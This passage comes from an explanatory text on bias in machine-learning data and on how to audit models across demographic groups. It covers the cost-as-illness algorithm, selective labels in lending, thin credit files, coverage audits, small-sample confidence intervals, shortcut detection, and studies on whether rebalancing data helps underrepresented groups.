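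The audit has to include people without a diagnosis, because re-examining only diagnosed patients would reveal false positives but no missed cases. The correction fixes the group's average but doesn't show which of the other undiagnosed people are ill. If doctors mostly miss cases with unusual symptoms, a single correction factor will also be wrong for individual patients, and developers will have to learn the unusual symptoms from the 80 missed cases the audit found.

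The English oximeter study was an audit of this kind. Every reading had a matching blood sample, and the researchers deliberately recruited more patients with darker skin, so that White people made up only 31% of those whose ethnic group was known. Using blood samples as the gold standard limited the study to critically ill patients who already had a tube in an artery. Poor circulation in such patients may make the oximeters' errors larger than they would be at home.

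### Spending in place of illness

Correct data can still cause problems when developers use them for the wrong purpose. Many American health systems use software to choose patients with complex needs for programmes that provide extra care. The software predicts each patient's future medical costs, on the reasoning that sick people cost more. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined one such system, which automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3% and left the decision to a doctor for those between the 55th and 96th percentiles.

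At the 97th percentile of the software's scores, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients with the same score. They also showed more signs of uncontrolled disease. The software predicted costs about equally well for both races. But because access to care was unequal, the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, so an accurate forecast of spending was a biased measure of illness.

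Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated an unbiased selection by replacing healthier White patients above the automatic threshold with sicker Black patients below it. Black patients' share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) offers a way to look for such problems in advance. The method comes from the social sciences, where researchers often study a *construct*, something they cannot observe directly, such as illness, creditworthiness or the quality of a teacher. *Construct validity* is how well a measure captures its construct, and *construct reliability* is how closely repeated measurements agree. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) explains that systematic errors reduce validity and random errors reduce reliability. The 12% in group B's records is highly reliable but not valid.

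Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven parts, which *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020) also uses to examine a measure of bias in search engines. Here they are with health spending as the measure and illness as the construct:

| Part | What to ask | Spending as a measure of illness |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Does the measure look plausible? | Yes, since sick people usually cost more |
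| Content validity | Does it cover every relevant aspect of the construct? | No, it leaves out illness that nobody treated |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other measures of the construct? | Roughly, but not equally for Black and White patients |
| Discriminant validity | What else does it capture? | Access to care |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict relevant things that people can observe? | Later costs, yes; uncontrolled disease, unevenly |
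| Hypothesis validity | Does it support what researchers already know? | No, it makes a group with worse access to care look healthier |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | Sicker Black patients lose places to healthier White patients |

*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity check would have accepted spending as a sound measure. That is true if the check treats spending as a measure of how much care people *use*, or looks only at averages over all patients. But Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias with a fairly ordinary check of convergent validity, by comparing spending with another measure of illness separately for each race.

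The remedy is to change what the algorithm predicts. When the manufacturer worked with Obermeyer and colleagues on a target that combined health with cost, the excess of chronic illness among Black patients at a given score fell by 84%. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* repeats the original researchers' caution that their findings came from one algorithm at one academic medical centre, but the manufacturer found the same bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients.

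Choosing a target doesn't have to take much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tests AEquity, a tool for comparing possible targets, on total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions. A sample of 1,024 patients balanced by race, 3% of the available data, was enough to identify chronic conditions as the least distorted target. But AEquity can only compare recorded data. Chronic conditions are counted only if doctors diagnose them, so if doctors miss more cases among Black patients, the count will still be too low for those patients.

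### Outcomes that nobody gets to see

Courts face the same problem of selective labels as banks, because they learn whether a defendant returns for trial only if a judge grants release. Developers who train a model on such outcomes have them only for people someone had already judged a good risk.

The damage depends on what the earlier decision-maker knew. If loan officers used only information that the model also receives, approved applicants should resemble rejected applicants with the same attributes, and the model lacks data only on the kinds of people nobody approved. The problem is worse if the officers knew things that aren't in the records.

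In a hypothetical case, 1,000 loan applicants have identical credit files. Half have secure jobs, and 10% of these would default on a loan. Of the other half, 40% would. The files do not mention job security, but loan officers ask about it and approve 450 of the applicants with secure jobs and 50 of the others. Of these 500 loans, 65 (13%) end in default. A model trained on those loans will predict a 13% risk for anyone with this file, although the true figure for all 1,000 applicants is 25%. If officers question one group more closely than another, the model will understate risk by different amounts for the two groups.

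Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, studied American mortgages and could not observe whether rejected applicants would have repaid them. They dealt with this in two ways, one of which was to look up how those applicants had repaid other debts, such as car loans. Among approved applicants, for whom they could observe both, default on other loans correlated highly with default on the mortgage. Nobody can confirm that the same holds among rejected applicants, but their record on other debts is a reasonable substitute.

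Their other method relies on the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977, under which regulators examine whether banks meet the credit needs of their local communities. Banks approve more loans just before an examination, and the extra borrowers are people whom the bank would ordinarily have turned down by a small margin. If a bank usually makes 1,000 loans with 50 defaults, and before an examination makes 1,100 loans with 65 defaults to a similar pool of applicants, then the additional 100 borrowers account for 15 defaults, a rate of 15% compared with the usual 5%.

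The difference between those two rates also shows how well the bank's screening works. If it were useless, the additional borrowers would default no more often than the rest. The same reasoning applies to bail when cases are assigned to strict and lenient judges more or less at random, because the lenient judges release some defendants whom the strict ones would have detained. In both cases, the method reveals the outcomes of people near the cutoff but very little about those whom every bank or judge would refuse. A lender can learn more about them by accepting some applicants it would normally reject.

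### Thin files

A credit report can be accurate and still contain very little. Someone with one loan and two years of history has what lenders call a *thin file*. Scores computed from thin files may be right on average, but they are noisy predictions of whether a particular person will repay.

Blattner and Nelson measured the noise by linking credit reports on 50 million Americans to property records and to a marketing database with personal characteristics. They checked how well a widely used credit score, VantageScore 3.0, predicted later default among mortgage applicants. Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen person who defaulted had a worse score than a randomly chosen one who did not. The AUC was 7% to 9% lower for minority or low-income applicants than for other applicants.

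Blattner and Nelson tested whether the gap came from the scoring model, which must work for everyone and is not allowed to use race. They trained separate models for each group and, in another test, gave disadvantaged groups more weight in training. Neither change reduced the gap meaningfully, whether they used a simple statistical model or advanced machine learning with hundreds of inputs. Differences in what the files contained, such as the number of loans, the years of history, the variety of accounts and past defaults, explained about half of the gap. The rest was concentrated among people with no recorded default. Blattner and Nelson attribute this partly to differences in how defaults get reported and partly to some groups' defaults being harder to predict, a problem that better records might not fix.

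Noise hurts good applicants even when it favours nobody on average, because a sensible lender pays less attention to a noisy score. If true creditworthiness varies around an average $\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, the score adds noise with standard deviation $\tau$, and both follow a normal distribution, the lender's best estimate is

$$\text{estimate} = \mu + \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}\,(\text{score} - \mu)$$

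Blattner and Nelson estimate that the noise is 2.2 times as large for minority applicants. Set $\sigma$ to 1 and let $\tau$ be 0.5 for the majority and 1.1 for the minority. An applicant who scores 2 points above average then gets an estimate of 1.6 above average in the majority and only 0.9 in the minority. If the lender requires an estimate of at least 1, it approves the majority applicant and rejects the minority applicant with the same score. Overall it approves 13% of the majority and 7% of the minority, although the two groups are equally creditworthy. (A lender with a low bar would do the opposite, since noise also pulls weak applicants up towards the average.)

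In Blattner and Nelson's model of the mortgage market, making credit scores equally precise for everyone cuts the disparity in approval rates by up to half. Nearly half of the additional approvals for minority applicants come from lenders rejecting fewer applicants to whom lending made economic sense. The model leaves out interest rates and competition between lenders, so these results are more a guide to the size of the problem than a forecast.

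The fix is to add more information to credit files, such as rent payments, if these predict repayment. Waiting for the files to fill up may not work, because people build a credit history by borrowing, and a thin file makes it harder to get a loan.

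## How can one tell which groups are missing, and how well a model serves a small group?

Developers look for gaps between groups by counting who is in the data, which is called a coverage audit, and by measuring the finished model's errors separately for each group. Both tasks get harder as the groups get smaller.

### A coverage audit

An audit starts with a choice of attributes, which limits what it can find. The auditors then compare each group's share of the data with an outside benchmark. Suppose 1,000 patient records from a city break down like this:

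| | Main language, under 70 | Main language, 70 or over | Other language, under 70 | Other language, 70 or over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 420 | 90 | 45 | 4 |
| Men | 330 | 80 | 25 | 6 |

According to the census, 12% of residents speak another language at home and 20% are 70 or over, compared with 8% and 18% of people in the records. The shortage is proportionally larger for people who belong to both groups, who make up 3% of residents but only 1% of the records. *Representation Bias in Data* (Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem in a medical dataset that is evenly sampled by age but may still be uneven among pregnant people. A census is also an imperfect benchmark, because it undercounts some groups and rarely records attributes such as skin tone.

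A group's share of the data doesn't show whether it has enough members to learn from, so the next step is to count them. Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish (2018), in *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset*, define a *pattern* as a combination of attribute values in which any attribute may be left open. "Men aged 70 or over, any language" is a pattern. Three two-valued attributes give 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 patterns, including the one that leaves all three open. A pattern is *uncovered* if the number of records that match it is below a threshold, here 30.

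If a pattern is uncovered, every narrower pattern inside it is uncovered too, and listing them all would bury the useful information. Asudeh and colleagues therefore search for *maximal uncovered patterns*, which have too few records although every pattern one step broader has enough. One of their algorithms works from the top down:

1. Check each single value. The smallest group, speakers of another language, has 80 records, so all six values pass.
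2. Check each pair. Speakers of another language aged 70 or over have only 10 records, so this pair fails. The search skips the women and men within it.
3. Check the remaining combinations of three. Men under 70 who speak another language have 25 records and fail, although every broader pattern containing them passes.

The audit reports two patterns instead of the four that fall below 30. Someone who knows the subject then has to remove combinations that are impossible or don't matter.

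Asudeh and colleagues tried this on records of 6,889 American criminal defendants, which the news organisation ProPublica had published to investigate COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. They used sex, age, race and marital status, with a threshold of only 10. Every value passed on its own, but the search found 65 maximal uncovered patterns, 19 of which involved two attributes. For example, the data included only two widowed Hispanic people, both of whom had offended several times. Filling such gaps can take fewer new records than there are patterns, because one record can count towards several. Once implausible combinations were ruled out, the algorithm needed only five kinds of people to cover every pair of attributes, including widowed Hispanic people aged 20 to 40.

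The threshold of 30 is a statistical rule of thumb, and the evidence for it here is weak. Asudeh and colleagues held out 20 Hispanic women for testing and trained a classifier on data that included 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80 other Hispanic women. With none in the training data, accuracy on the test group was below 50%, while overall accuracy was 76%. Accuracy on the group rose as more were added, and the gains slowed at around 40, which they take as support for the rule. But a test group of 20 is too small to show where the gains slow, because each woman changes the measured accuracy by five percentage points, and 10 correct answers out of 20 are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 27% to 73%.

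### How combinations multiply

Eight ordinary survey variables produced 57,600 combinations, and gaps in coverage multiply as the number of combinations grows. Asudeh and colleagues studied a sample of 1,000 Airbnb listings with 13 attributes, counting a combination of attribute values as uncovered if fewer than 50 listings matched it. They found several thousand maximal uncovered patterns, which are uncovered combinations that become covered when any one attribute is dropped. Only one involved a single attribute, and fewer than 40 involved two. No collector could fill all these gaps, so the researchers suggest covering the broadest ones first.

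Deliberately collecting diverse data doesn't prevent this. FHIBE, the consented collection from Xiang and colleagues, has 10,318 images of 1,981 people. Dividing the images by pronoun and age gives 23 groups. Adding skin tone gives 92, and then adding ancestry, in 20 subregions, gives 1,234. The median group has 9 images, while the largest has 1,129. Since the main participants supplied about six images each, a typical group may contain only one or two people. The categories allow 6 × 5 × 20 × 6 = 3,600 combinations, so nearly two thirds have no images.

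Auditors who check one attribute at a time can miss harm to groups defined by a combination of attributes. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) found that in about 70% of 31,154 cases, a change made a model fairer on one attribute but worse for a combination of attributes, mostly because accuracy fell for the worst-served combination. Some of these drops are probably due to chance, since retraining a model can by itself shift its accuracy on a small group.

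### What nine cases can show

Suppose a model makes one error on the nine images of a median FHIBE group. The observed error rate is 11%, but the true rate could be very different. The *Clopper–Pearson interval* gives a range of plausible true rates by excluding those that would make this result surprising. If the true rate were 0.3%, the model would make one or more errors in nine only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 48%, the model would make one error or none only 2.5% of the time. The 95% interval therefore runs from 0.3% to 48%, so the model could be excellent for this group or close to useless.

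The textbook formula, which assumes that averages follow a normal distribution, gives −9% to 32% for the same data. For nine images without an error, it gives 0% with no uncertainty, while the Clopper–Pearson interval extends to 34%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests of language models to measure how often such intervals contain the true value. Even with 100 questions, the textbook formula's "95%" intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. *Bootstrap* intervals, made by repeatedly resampling the same data, were also too narrow. The Clopper–Pearson interval tends to be too wide, so Bowyer and colleagues recommend the *Wilson interval*, which here gives 2% to 44%, or a simple Bayesian one, which gives 3% to 45%.

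All these intervals assume the nine results are independent. If the images show two people, and errors on the same person's images have a correlation of 0.5, the nine images carry about as much information as three independent ones. Bowyer and colleagues found that the standard correction for such clusters also fails in small tests.

For larger groups the textbook formula works well enough to plan a test. To measure an error rate $p$ to within a margin $m$, with 95% confidence, the number of cases needed is about

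$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

For a true error rate of 10%, this gives:

| Margin of error | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| ± 10 points | 35 |
| ± 5 points | 138 |
| ± 2 points | 864 |
| ± 1 point | 3,457 |

These numbers include only the cases the measure uses. For example, to learn how often a model misses a disease, testers need people who have it. If 5% of a group are ill, finding 864 sick members means examining about 17,300 people. The small group in the city from the first section has only 10,000 members, so no test there could be that precise.

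### Testing hundreds of groups at once

Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If a model served all 1,234 FHIBE groups equally well, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would still flag about 62 of them. Xiang and colleagues limited this with the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. Comparing every pair of 100 groups takes 4,950 tests, so a difference counts only if chance would produce it no more than about once in 100,000 times. They also required at least ten people per group, a minimum that would exclude at least half of the 1,234 groups. These rules make the reported gaps more trustworthy but leave the smallest groups untested.

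A high error rate for a combination of attributes can also be just the sum of their separate effects. Suppose a model's error rate is 5% for men under 70, 3 points higher for women and 4 points higher for people over 70. If the effects add up, the rate for women over 70 is 12%, which is worse than for either attribute alone, even though the combination has no extra effect. Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, show that many audits of language models count this as an *interaction*, an effect specific to the combination. They built 150 artificial datasets without any interactions and tested 738 subgroups in each. The usual criterion flagged an average of 66 subgroups per dataset, while their method, which compares each subgroup with the sum of the separate effects, flagged 0.09. When they added real interactions, their method found 84% of them, compared with 32% for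 a repaired version of the usual criterion.

Women over 70 face a 12% error rate whichever explanation is right, so an audit of how well the model serves them should report it. The explanation matters more for choosing a remedy. If the effects of sex and age add up, developers can look for what goes wrong for women in general and for older people in general, and both groups are far easier to recruit from than women over 70.

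### Borrowing strength from other groups

Statisticians can improve estimates for small groups by using data from similar groups. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) starts with a test set of 5,000 diabetes patients. It included 2,689 women, of whom 620 were over 80, and only 6 of those were Hispanic. Nearly half of the 32 combinations of sex, age and race had fewer than 25 patients.

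In the simplest *hierarchical model*, each group has its own error rate, and these rates vary around a common average. The best estimate for a group lies between its observed rate and that average. The weight on the observed rate is $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\tau^2)$, the same formula a lender uses to discount a noisy credit score. Here $\sigma$ is the spread of true error rates between groups and $\tau$ is the standard error of the group's observed rate. If the average error rate is 10% and $\sigma$ is 5 points, then for a group with nine cases $\tau$ is about 10 points and the weight is 0.2. A group with three errors in nine, or 33%, therefore gets an estimate of about 15%. With 900 cases, the weight would be 0.96 and the estimate would be close to the observed rate.

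Pooling reduces random error but introduces bias. If the model's true failure rate for the group with nine cases is 30%, the pooled estimate will average 14%. Most small groups with high measured failure rates have them by chance, and pooling corrects those estimates. But it also hides the few groups that the model serves very badly, which auditors most need to find.

Herlihy and colleagues reduce this bias by pulling each group's estimate towards the value predicted from its age, sex, race and clinical history, instead of towards a single average. To test the method, they treated 73,988 hospital admissions as the full population, drew test sets of 5,000 and compared the resulting estimates with the full population's values. Pooling was much more accurate than estimating each group separately, especially for groups of 25 or fewer, although simpler pooling methods did nearly as well. But the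 confidence intervals shrank by at most 20%. An older method gave narrower intervals, but they too often failed to contain the true value. Even after pooling, the test set showed no detectable difference between groups in how often the model missed patients who would return to hospital. Herlihy and colleagues rightly call this result inconclusive rather than evidence of equal performance.

### When nobody recorded the group

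All these calculations require knowing who belongs to which group, and many datasets don't record it, sometimes because the law restricts such data. Asking people directly is usually the most accurate way to learn how they identify. But some decline to answer, some fit several categories, and paying scarce groups more gives people a reason to misreport their group.

Researchers have often guessed instead, by having annotators or software label photographs. Xiang and colleagues object that wrong guesses can hurt the people labeled and undermine any study that relies on the labels. When they tested CLIP, a widely used model that links images with text, it often assigned the wrong gender to people whose hair didn't fit the stereotype, such as men with long hair. ICT Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* describes a model that appeared to predict gender from photographs of eyes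 but relied mainly on mascara. An audit using these labels would count the least typical members of a group as part of another group, which would hide any errors that affect them.

Auditors can also guess people's group from their names and addresses. Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, a common American method, starts with the share of people with a given surname who belong to a group, then adjusts it for the neighbourhood. For example, 20% of people with a surname might belong to a group that makes up 10% of the country. Someone with that surname would then have an estimated 77% chance of membership in a neighbourhood where the group is 60% of residents, but a 4% chance where it is 2%. An audit that counts only people above 50% will therefore find members who live near one another and miss those who live elsewhere. The method can also be wrong about people who got their surname through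 marriage or adoption.

When a group is small, even a low rate of mislabelling can hide how badly a model serves it. In the city of one million, the model was wrong for 30% of the 1% group and 5% of everyone else. Suppose a program that labels people as members or outsiders is right about 95% of each. It correctly labels 9,500 members, but it also labels 49,500 outsiders as members. The model's error rate among people labelled as members is then 9%, and the measured gap is 4 points instead of the true 25.

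As with missed diagnoses, auditors can correct for this by taking a random sample, in this case asking the people in it which group they belong to. The correction works if the labelling errors are unrelated to the model's errors. But when the labelling program and the model use the same photographs, they may well make errors on the same faces.

### Finding failures without group labels

Another approach is to look for what a model's errors have in common. Xiang and colleagues fitted regressions and decision trees to predict, from FHIBE's detailed annotations, which images a model would get wrong. One face detector did worse on people who use "he" pronouns partly because baldness made faces harder to detect. Programs that divide a face into its parts did worse on older people largely because of grey or white facial hair. Knowing the cause sometimes suggests a better remedy than recruiting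 more people from the group. Face verification was less accurate for people who use "she" pronouns because their hairstyles varied more between pictures, so developers could train the model to match faces despite changes of hairstyle.

That method still needs annotations of things like hair. Without them, auditors can cluster examples by the model's internal numerical summary of each one and inspect the clusters with the most errors. In a classic case, a model meant to find collapsed lungs in X-rays can learn to detect the chest drains doctors use to treat them. It then does well on patients already under treatment but may miss the untreated ones who need the diagnosis. Auditors might find this failure from a cluster of untreated patients, but not from demographic labels. *CIFA* (2026) combines the two approaches for face analysis by searching for failures across demographic attributes, the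 context of the picture and combinations of both.

Searching many small clusters for a model's weaknesses creates false discoveries. If a model has a 10% error rate everywhere and an auditor sorts 1,000 cases into 50 clusters of 20, the worst cluster will typically contain five or six errors by chance, an apparent rate of 25% to 30%. A cluster should count as a real weakness only if the model also does badly on similar cases that were not used in the search.

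### G-AUDIT

Developers can look for some of these traps before they train a model. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the FDA built a tool for this called G-AUDIT. They described it in a preprint, *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025), and published it in 2026. It looks for *shortcuts*, features that predict the label in the dataset for reasons unrelated to the disease. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* describes a dataset that combined images from a cancer clinic and a general skin clinic. The cancer clinic used a different camera and often placed a ruler beside the lesion. A model could learn to associate rulers with cancer and then fail on a patient's phone picture without a ruler.

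G-AUDIT gives each recorded attribute two scores. *Utility* is how much knowing the attribute reduces uncertainty about the label. *Detectability* is how well a separate model can recover the attribute from the image, text or table. That model might infer the attribute from signs of the disease, so where disease affects the image, the researchers train separate models on malignant and benign cases. An attribute is a likely shortcut if both scores are high, although an expert still has to judge whether it is medically relevant.

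Drenkow and colleagues applied the tool to ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 images of skin lesions, leaving out any with missing attributes.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Site on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

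The size of an image can reveal which camera or clinic produced it, even though it has nothing to do with cancer. To estimate the possible damage, the researchers added an artificial mark to the images that was as informative as attributes like this, trained a model, and then reversed the link between the mark and disease. The model's AUC fell by about 0.2. This is a worst case, since the mark was perfectly visible and such a link would rarely reverse completely in real clinics.

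The highest-scoring attributes were often not demographic in other data either. Models had to check 5,201 passages from medical records for language that stigmatises patients, and clinical specialty was more informative than race or sex in two of the three tasks. A model that uses specialty as a shortcut could still treat demographic groups differently, because all the obstetrics patients were female and about 95% of the children's-medicine patients were Black.

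Tests for shortcuts can raise false alarms. *ShortKit-ML* compares 12 such tests, applied to the internal representations of medical-imaging models. On simulated data without a shortcut, three of the tests reported one. A rule requiring at least seven tests to agree removed the false alarms, but it would have missed a weak shortcut that only five detected.

G-AUDIT also cannot detect groups that are missing from a dataset. Skin colour has a utility of zero in the table because it gives almost no information about which lesions are malignant. A collection with only ten images of dark skin would get the same score if the share of malignant lesions among them matched the rest, so developers still need to count the images from each group.

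## Does adding data from a group make a model better for that group?

A model may perform poorly for a group for reasons unrelated to how few of its members are in the data. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) splits a group's error into three parts, and collecting more records of the same kind mainly reduces one of them.

- *Noise* is the error that even the best possible model would make with the recorded information. If two patients have identical records and only one is ill, any model will be wrong about one of them.
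- *Bias*, in this statistical sense, is the error of a model that cannot fit the group well, such as a straight line fitted to a curved relationship. Its typical prediction stays wrong however many people it learns from.
- *Variance* is the error that depends on which people happened to be in the training set. A model trained on a different 100 members of the group would make somewhat different predictions.

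For squared error, the three parts add up to the group risk:

$$R_g = N_g + B_g + V_g$$

For yes-or-no predictions the formula needs correction factors, because random variation sometimes turns a wrong typical prediction into a right one.

More data reduces variance. In the city from the first section, the model was wrong for 30% of the small group. Suppose that 10 of those percentage points come from noise, 5 from bias and 15 from variance, and that the variance part is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of group members in the training set.

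| Members in training set | Noise | Bias | Variance | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 5% | 15% | 30% |
| 400 | 10% | 5% | 7.5% | 22.5% |
| 2,500 | 10% | 5% | 3% | 18% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 5% | 1.5% | 16.5% |

Adding the first 300 extra people reduces error by 7.5 percentage points, while adding the last 7,500 reduces it by 1.5. To get below 15%, developers would need a more flexible model, which can reduce bias, or more information about each patient, such as another blood test, which can reduce noise. Chen and colleagues also prove that if two groups differ in noise, no model can be equally accurate for both unless developers give it more information or accept more bias or variance than the best possible model has.

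### Some gaps close with more data and others do not

Chen and colleagues trained models on larger and larger samples and fitted a curve to each group's error. The curve has the form $\alpha n^{-\beta} + \delta$, where $n$ is the number of training examples from the group and $\delta$ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. (Rolf and colleagues later added a term for data from other groups.)

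Chen and colleagues' first dataset was 32,561 US census records, from which a model predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year. The model missed 45% of the women who earned that much and 39% of the men. Raising the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut the difference between the sexes by 40%, but the fitted curves suggest that unlimited data would still leave a gap of about 4 percentage points. The model also wrongly predicted a high income for 11% of lower-earning men and 3% of lower-earning women, and the curves suggest that this 8-point gap would not shrink with more data. The largest disparity was among managers and executives, where the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men. They suggest recording more detailed job categories for this group, since the existing ones may explain men's salaries better than women's.

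A group's share of the data can be a poor guide to how well a model serves it. Chen and colleagues predicted deaths among 25,879 intensive-care patients from doctors' and nurses' notes. Their model had the lowest error for Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4% of the data, while White patients made up 71%. In another of their datasets, of book reviews, the squared error in predicting ratings was 0.36 for books by women and 0.22 for books by men. The curves of error against training-set size suggested that more reviews of books by the less represented sex could close this gap completely.

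Data from one group can also improve a model for another. When Chen and colleagues trained a separate model for each group in preliminary tests, error rates rose for both groups because each model was trained on fewer people.

### Face analysis after Gender Shades

The best-known example of developers shrinking a large accuracy gap between groups comes from face analysis. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess a person's sex from a photograph. About 80% of the people in one existing test collection and 86% in another had lighter skin, so Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. Buolamwini and another colleague repeated the test in August 2018, after all three companies had released new versions.

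| Program | Lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |

The programs did not get worse for lighter-skinned men. Amazon's program, which was not in the first test, was wrong about 31.4% of darker-skinned women in the second.

Both tests used the same photographs, so very little of Microsoft's original 20.8% error rate can have been noise. The errors were avoidable, but it is less clear that changes to the training data fixed them. IBM and Microsoft both stressed the importance of training data, but neither published its training set or explained what else it had changed.

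Those versions are long out of date, and guessing someone's sex is a different task from identifying them. In 2019, NIST, the US standards institute, tested face-recognition programs on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. Many were 10 to 100 times as likely to mistake photographs of two different people for the same person when those people were Asian or African American as when they were White.

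Newer facial recognition programs are generally better, but old ones can stay in use for years. In December 2025, British officials disclosed a test of the program that police use about 25,000 times a month to search the Police National Database. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims*, the false positive rate in some circumstances was 0.04% for White people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. It was 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women, so an audit by race alone would have found a large gap but missed that it fell mostly on Black women. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, these rates applied at a lower setting of the program, and the Home Office has since bought a replacement with "no statistically significant" bias. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology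 report* (2025), the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, complained that nobody had told it about the problem earlier.

Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that demographic gaps are also shrinking among the newest programs that estimate age from a face. But all these tests compare finished products, whose makers may have changed the data, the model and the training method together. To isolate the effect of data, researchers have to train the models themselves.

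### Women's share of chest X-rays

In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) trained models to recognise 14 conditions using images from a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. Women supplied 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training images. The researchers kept the total number of images and the number of cases of each disease constant, so that only the sex ratio changed. They repeated the experiment on 20 random splits of the data and measured AUC separately for men and women.

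Models trained only on men did worse on women than models trained only on women, and vice versa. Even when one sex made up 25% of the training images, average performance on that sex was significantly lower than with a balanced set. The general pattern also appeared in a second X-ray collection and with two other types of neural network.

In a study by Larrazabal and colleagues, a model trained on equal numbers of men and women did about as well on each sex as a model trained on that sex alone. They take this as evidence that diversity itself adds information. A simpler explanation is that the balanced sets already held thousands of images of women, so replacing the images of men with more images of women reduced variance only slightly.

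Later imaging studies have found weaker effects. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Weng and colleagues on chest X-rays and by Čevora and colleagues on outlining abdominal organs in scans. Both found that performance on women sometimes stayed flat or fell as their share of the training data rose. The paper also cites Claucich and colleagues, who found that equal shares did not always give the fairest results and attributed this to the task being harder for some groups than for others.

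### How balancing can widen a gap

Zhioua and Binkytė (2023), in *Shedding Light on Underrepresentation and Sampling Bias in Machine Learning*, found that adding people from a scarce group can increase a disparity. Using Dutch census records, they trained models on 100 men and between 2 and 100 women, chosen at random. As the numbers became more equal, the gaps between the sexes in false alarms, missed cases and overall error all widened, and only the gap in AUC did not. The same happened when they kept 100 women and added men, and they saw similar patterns in other datasets.

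A model trained on data that includes only two women can learn little about how women's outcomes differ from men's, so it treats both sexes much alike. With 100 women in the data, it can learn those differences, including any that result from past discrimination. In line with this, sex contributed more to the predictions as the data became more balanced.

When Zhioua and Binkytė added only women with positive outcomes, the gaps narrowed. But this also raises the women's recorded success rate, so the model may learn a rate that is too high. That could be acceptable in hiring if past decisions were unfair, but it would be dangerous in a medical model meant to estimate true risk. Zhioua and Binkytė also cite a comparison by Yan and colleagues in which techniques that balance outcomes instead of groups improved predictions but tended to increase discrimination.

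These experiments used at most 200 people in each training set, so they provide little evidence about large datasets. A wider gap also doesn't prove that a model has got worse for the group that gained data. If the model already makes fewer errors on women than on men, improving it only for women will widen the gap.

The same concern about outcomes applies to medical images. *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models* describes training sets ranging from one with equal disease rates in both sexes to one in which every ill person was male. A model trained on the most extreme set could use signs of a patient's sex as a shortcut to the diagnosis. That set has no images of ill women, so adding more images of healthy women would not fix the problem.

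### Eleven allocations and four datasets

Alloula and colleagues tried to find out why a group's share of the data matters so much in some cases and so little in others. Their models classified handwritten digits coloured red or green as even or odd, chest X-rays by whether they showed fluid around the lungs, skin lesions in the HAM10000 images by whether they were malignant, and online comments by whether they were toxic.

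For each dataset, they first trained a model on a random sample. They then trained it further (*fine-tuning*) on 11 sets of equal size, in which a group's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. They used three starting models and three splits of the data, for nine runs at each share. Finally, they fitted a straight line to the results. A slope of 0.10 means a model is about 10 percentage points more accurate on a group when all the fine-tuning data come from that group than when none do.

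The slopes ranged from 0 to 0.14 across the three real-world datasets. This table gives some of the averages for the two groups in each comparison when fine-tuning could change the whole model.

| Dataset | Groups compared | Accuracy slope |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Frontal or side view | 0.034 |
| Chest X-rays | Portable or fixed scanner | 0.026 |
| Chest X-rays | Under or over 60 | 0.009 |
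| Chest X-rays | Female or male | 0.004 |
| Chest X-rays | White or non-White | −0.003 |
| Skin images | Source of the image | 0.129 |
| Skin images | Female or male | 0.058 |
| Skin images | Random halves | −0.010 |
| Comments | Mentions sexual orientation or not | 0.094 |
| Comments | Mentions race or not | 0.037 |
| Comments | Random halves | 0.008 |

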